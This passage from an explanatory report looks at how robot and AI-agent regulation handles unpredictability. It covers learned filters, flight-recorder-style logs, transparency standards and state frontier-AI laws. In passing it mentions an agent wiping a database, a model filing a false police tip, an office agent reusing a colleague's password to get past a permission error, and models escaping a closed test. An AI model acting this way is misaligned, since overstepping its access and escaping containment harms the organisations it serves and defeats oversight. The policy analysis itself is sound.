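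The model showed clear signs of overfitting, meaning that it had memorised its training examples instead of learning something more general. Its average error (cross-entropy loss) on new examples rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 during training, whereas a model that answered "50%" every time would score about 0.69 (ln 2). So by the end the model was often extremely confident when it was wrong, and its uncertainty was little use as a warning. It also let through a third of the unacceptable cases, so it isn't a conservative safety filter, although Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut say its behaviour fits that aim.

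A learned limit of this kind is predictable in that, with frozen weights and no random step, it always gives the same description the same score. But nobody can tell from the weights which descriptions it will misjudge, so the designers have added a second opaque system to supervise the first. It would also miss the danger in the parcel robot's case, because "Take this medicine to the third floor" is an ethical task and the danger comes from a sub-goal that isn't in the description. Even if the governor checked every sub-goal, "wait beside the lift" would probably pass.

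*On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) suggests that engineering can't fully solve this problem. If a machine can't break a rule, it is *implicitly* ethical, and its maker can guarantee that it won't. An *explicitly* ethical machine makes its own judgements about what is right, which by the paper's definition rules out such a guarantee. The paper gives the example of a robot floor cleaner that reasons about the safety of toddlers near stairs. It may be safer than today's cleaners, but its maker can't promise that it will never push a child down the stairs. People would have to keep assessing its conduct, much as they assess one another's.

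Simple written limits can also produce surprises. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield and two colleagues programmed a small robot to keep other robots, which stood in for people, out of a danger zone. It succeeded when it had one robot to protect, but with two it failed to save either in 14 of 33 runs because it wasted time switching between them. Anyone could read the rule, but it didn't specify how to choose between two robots in danger.

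The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, sensibly relies on limits that learning can't change. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must not alter its own rules, even while learning, if this could create a hazard. However, people have to define the task and the space, and they may define them too broadly. For example, "deliver parcels within this building" doesn't exclude the fire door. Frameworks should require written limits for the dangers people can name. A learned filter can be a useful addition if it can only block actions and never permit what a written limit forbids. Designers also need to check that the machine can stop safely, because an arm supporting a patient shouldn't suddenly retreat.

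### A record of what the machine did

When these limits fail, investigators need to find out why. Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot carry an *ethical black box*, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and decisions. Winfield has illustrated the need with an invented case in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders aimlessly. The robot should have called for help. Without a record, investigators can't tell whether it failed to detect her, misjudged the situation, or tried to call and couldn't connect.

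A good recorder would help with all three kinds of unpredictability, but each needs different data. If a robot's behaviour varies between runs, investigators need its random draws, or the seed that produced them, to repeat the run. If the robot is deterministic but opaque, they need the exact inputs so that they can replay the incident and change one thing at a time. If it learns in use, they also need the version of the weights it was running at the time. For an agent on a shared server, they may also need a record of how the server batched requests. Topcu and colleagues note that determinism makes failures easier to trace, which is a good reason to prefer it in dangerous settings, although it doesn't make a machine safe.

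In *Ethical Governance Is Essential to Building Trust in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2018), Winfield and Jirotka argue that recorders and standards work only in organisations that take ethics seriously. They ask each organisation to publish a code of conduct that includes a way for employees to raise concerns without reprisal, train all its staff in ethics, and assess the ethical risks of new products with the people those products affect. The organisation should also be open about how it does this, and value the process instead of using it as a smokescreen. Most of this is hard for an outsider to check, and the last requirement is nearly impossible to enforce.

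The IEEE, an engineering association, has made part of this idea measurable. Its standard 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, describes levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At level 3, a user can ask the machine why it just did something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. The level 4 question is particularly useful for an unpredictable machine, since a porter could ask it, before sending it out, what it will do if the lift is slow. But a learned system's answers may not match what it does, so the manufacturer would have to test them against the system's behaviour.

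Standard 7001 is voluntary and does not set the level of transparency that a given machine must reach. The AI Act goes further by requiring high-risk systems to log events automatically so that people can trace how they worked. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log can show that the robot stopped in a doorway for four minutes without showing why its network stopped it there. Logs are also useful only if somebody reads them, and continuous video from a clinic's corridors would record many patients who had no accident. Frameworks should require machines to keep a short rolling record and save it when something goes wrong, and should give both the manufacturer and independent investigators access to it.

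### Named people and reported incidents

A record is more useful if somebody has a duty to act on it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations that use AI agents to limit in advance what each agent can access and do, divide responsibilities clearly among the people involved, and choose when a person must approve an action. It also recommends testing agents before release, monitoring them afterwards and training their users. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

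California, New York and Illinois have instead passed binding laws for companies that develop the most powerful AI models.

| Framework | Whom it covers | Notable duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Organisations that deploy agents | Divide responsibilities and set points for human approval | Voluntary |
| California | All frontier developers, large or small | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
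| New York | Large frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | Large frontier developers | Pay for an independent audit every year from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also gives the state's deadline. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies.

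Reporting matters most for failures that are too rare for any one user to recognise as a pattern. At the failure rate used earlier, a clinic with one parcel robot will see a serious injury about once in 12 years, while the manufacturer can expect more than one a day across all its robots. If a single fault caused all these injuries, about 16 more people would be hurt before a 15-day reporting deadline, compared with about three before a 72-hour deadline. The shorter deadline is therefore worthwhile, provided the regulator can act on the report and warn other users.

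However, none of the three state laws would apply to the robot's manufacturer unless it also developed frontier models. Even for the companies it covers, California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception counts if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that wipes a small company's database would usually meet neither test. Singapore's framework covers the everyday uses that the American laws leave out, but it is voluntary, so it can't force an organisation to tell others about a failure.

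The two approaches would work better together. A framework should require each organisation to name someone who can change or stop the agent. It should also require reports of serious near misses as well as injuries. When Claude submitted its false tip to the Philadelphia police, the only harm was some wasted time, but a report could have warned other developers.

### What the rules leave out

The table shows what each requirement can do about each kind of unpredictability.

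| Requirement | Varies between runs | Fixed but unforeseen | Changes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change control plan | Little help | Keeps the existing faults | Tests each planned change |
| Trials and assurance case | Measures the variation in tested conditions | Finds faults that somebody looks for | Goes out of date |
| Written limits on actions | Apply on every run | Block only the dangers on the list | Still apply if learning can't alter them |
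| Learned limits | Give the same verdict on the same input, if frozen | May miss unfamiliar cases | Can go out of date |
| Recorder | Allows a replay if it stores the random draws | Helps explain a failure afterwards | Shows which version was running |
| Named person and incident reports | Reveal rare failures across many users | Warn others after the first case | Can reveal a trend |

The middle column is the weakest because, before the first accident, every requirement depends on somebody having thought of the danger. The requirements may all fail to stop a harmful sub-goal that nobody imagined. That is a reason to limit what a new machine can damage, as Railway did when it delayed deletions by 48 hours, as well as list what it must not do.

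Some machines change their behavior without retraining. An office agent may keep notes on past jobs and read them before starting the next one. If it once got past a permission error by using a colleague's password, its notes may lead it to do so again. The developer can truthfully say that the weights are frozen. An ordinary office agent is also not a medical device and, in most cases, not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so no change control rule described here would apply to it.

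Machines still in development are another omission. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies to an agent that escapes a closed test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. A rule that takes effect only when a company releases its product comes too late to prevent an accident during testing.

The rules also mostly apply to one machine at a time. Suppose the clinic's lift learns that few people travel to the third floor in the evening and begins to wait elsewhere. The parcel robot, which hasn't changed, now waits in the fire doorway for four minutes instead of 20 seconds. The lift's manufacturer planned for this kind of learning, and the robot's manufacturer tested the robot with an ordinary lift. Both may have followed their assurance cases exactly. Fire-safety law may require the clinic to keep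 the door shut, but none of the rules described here requires anyone to test the two machines together.
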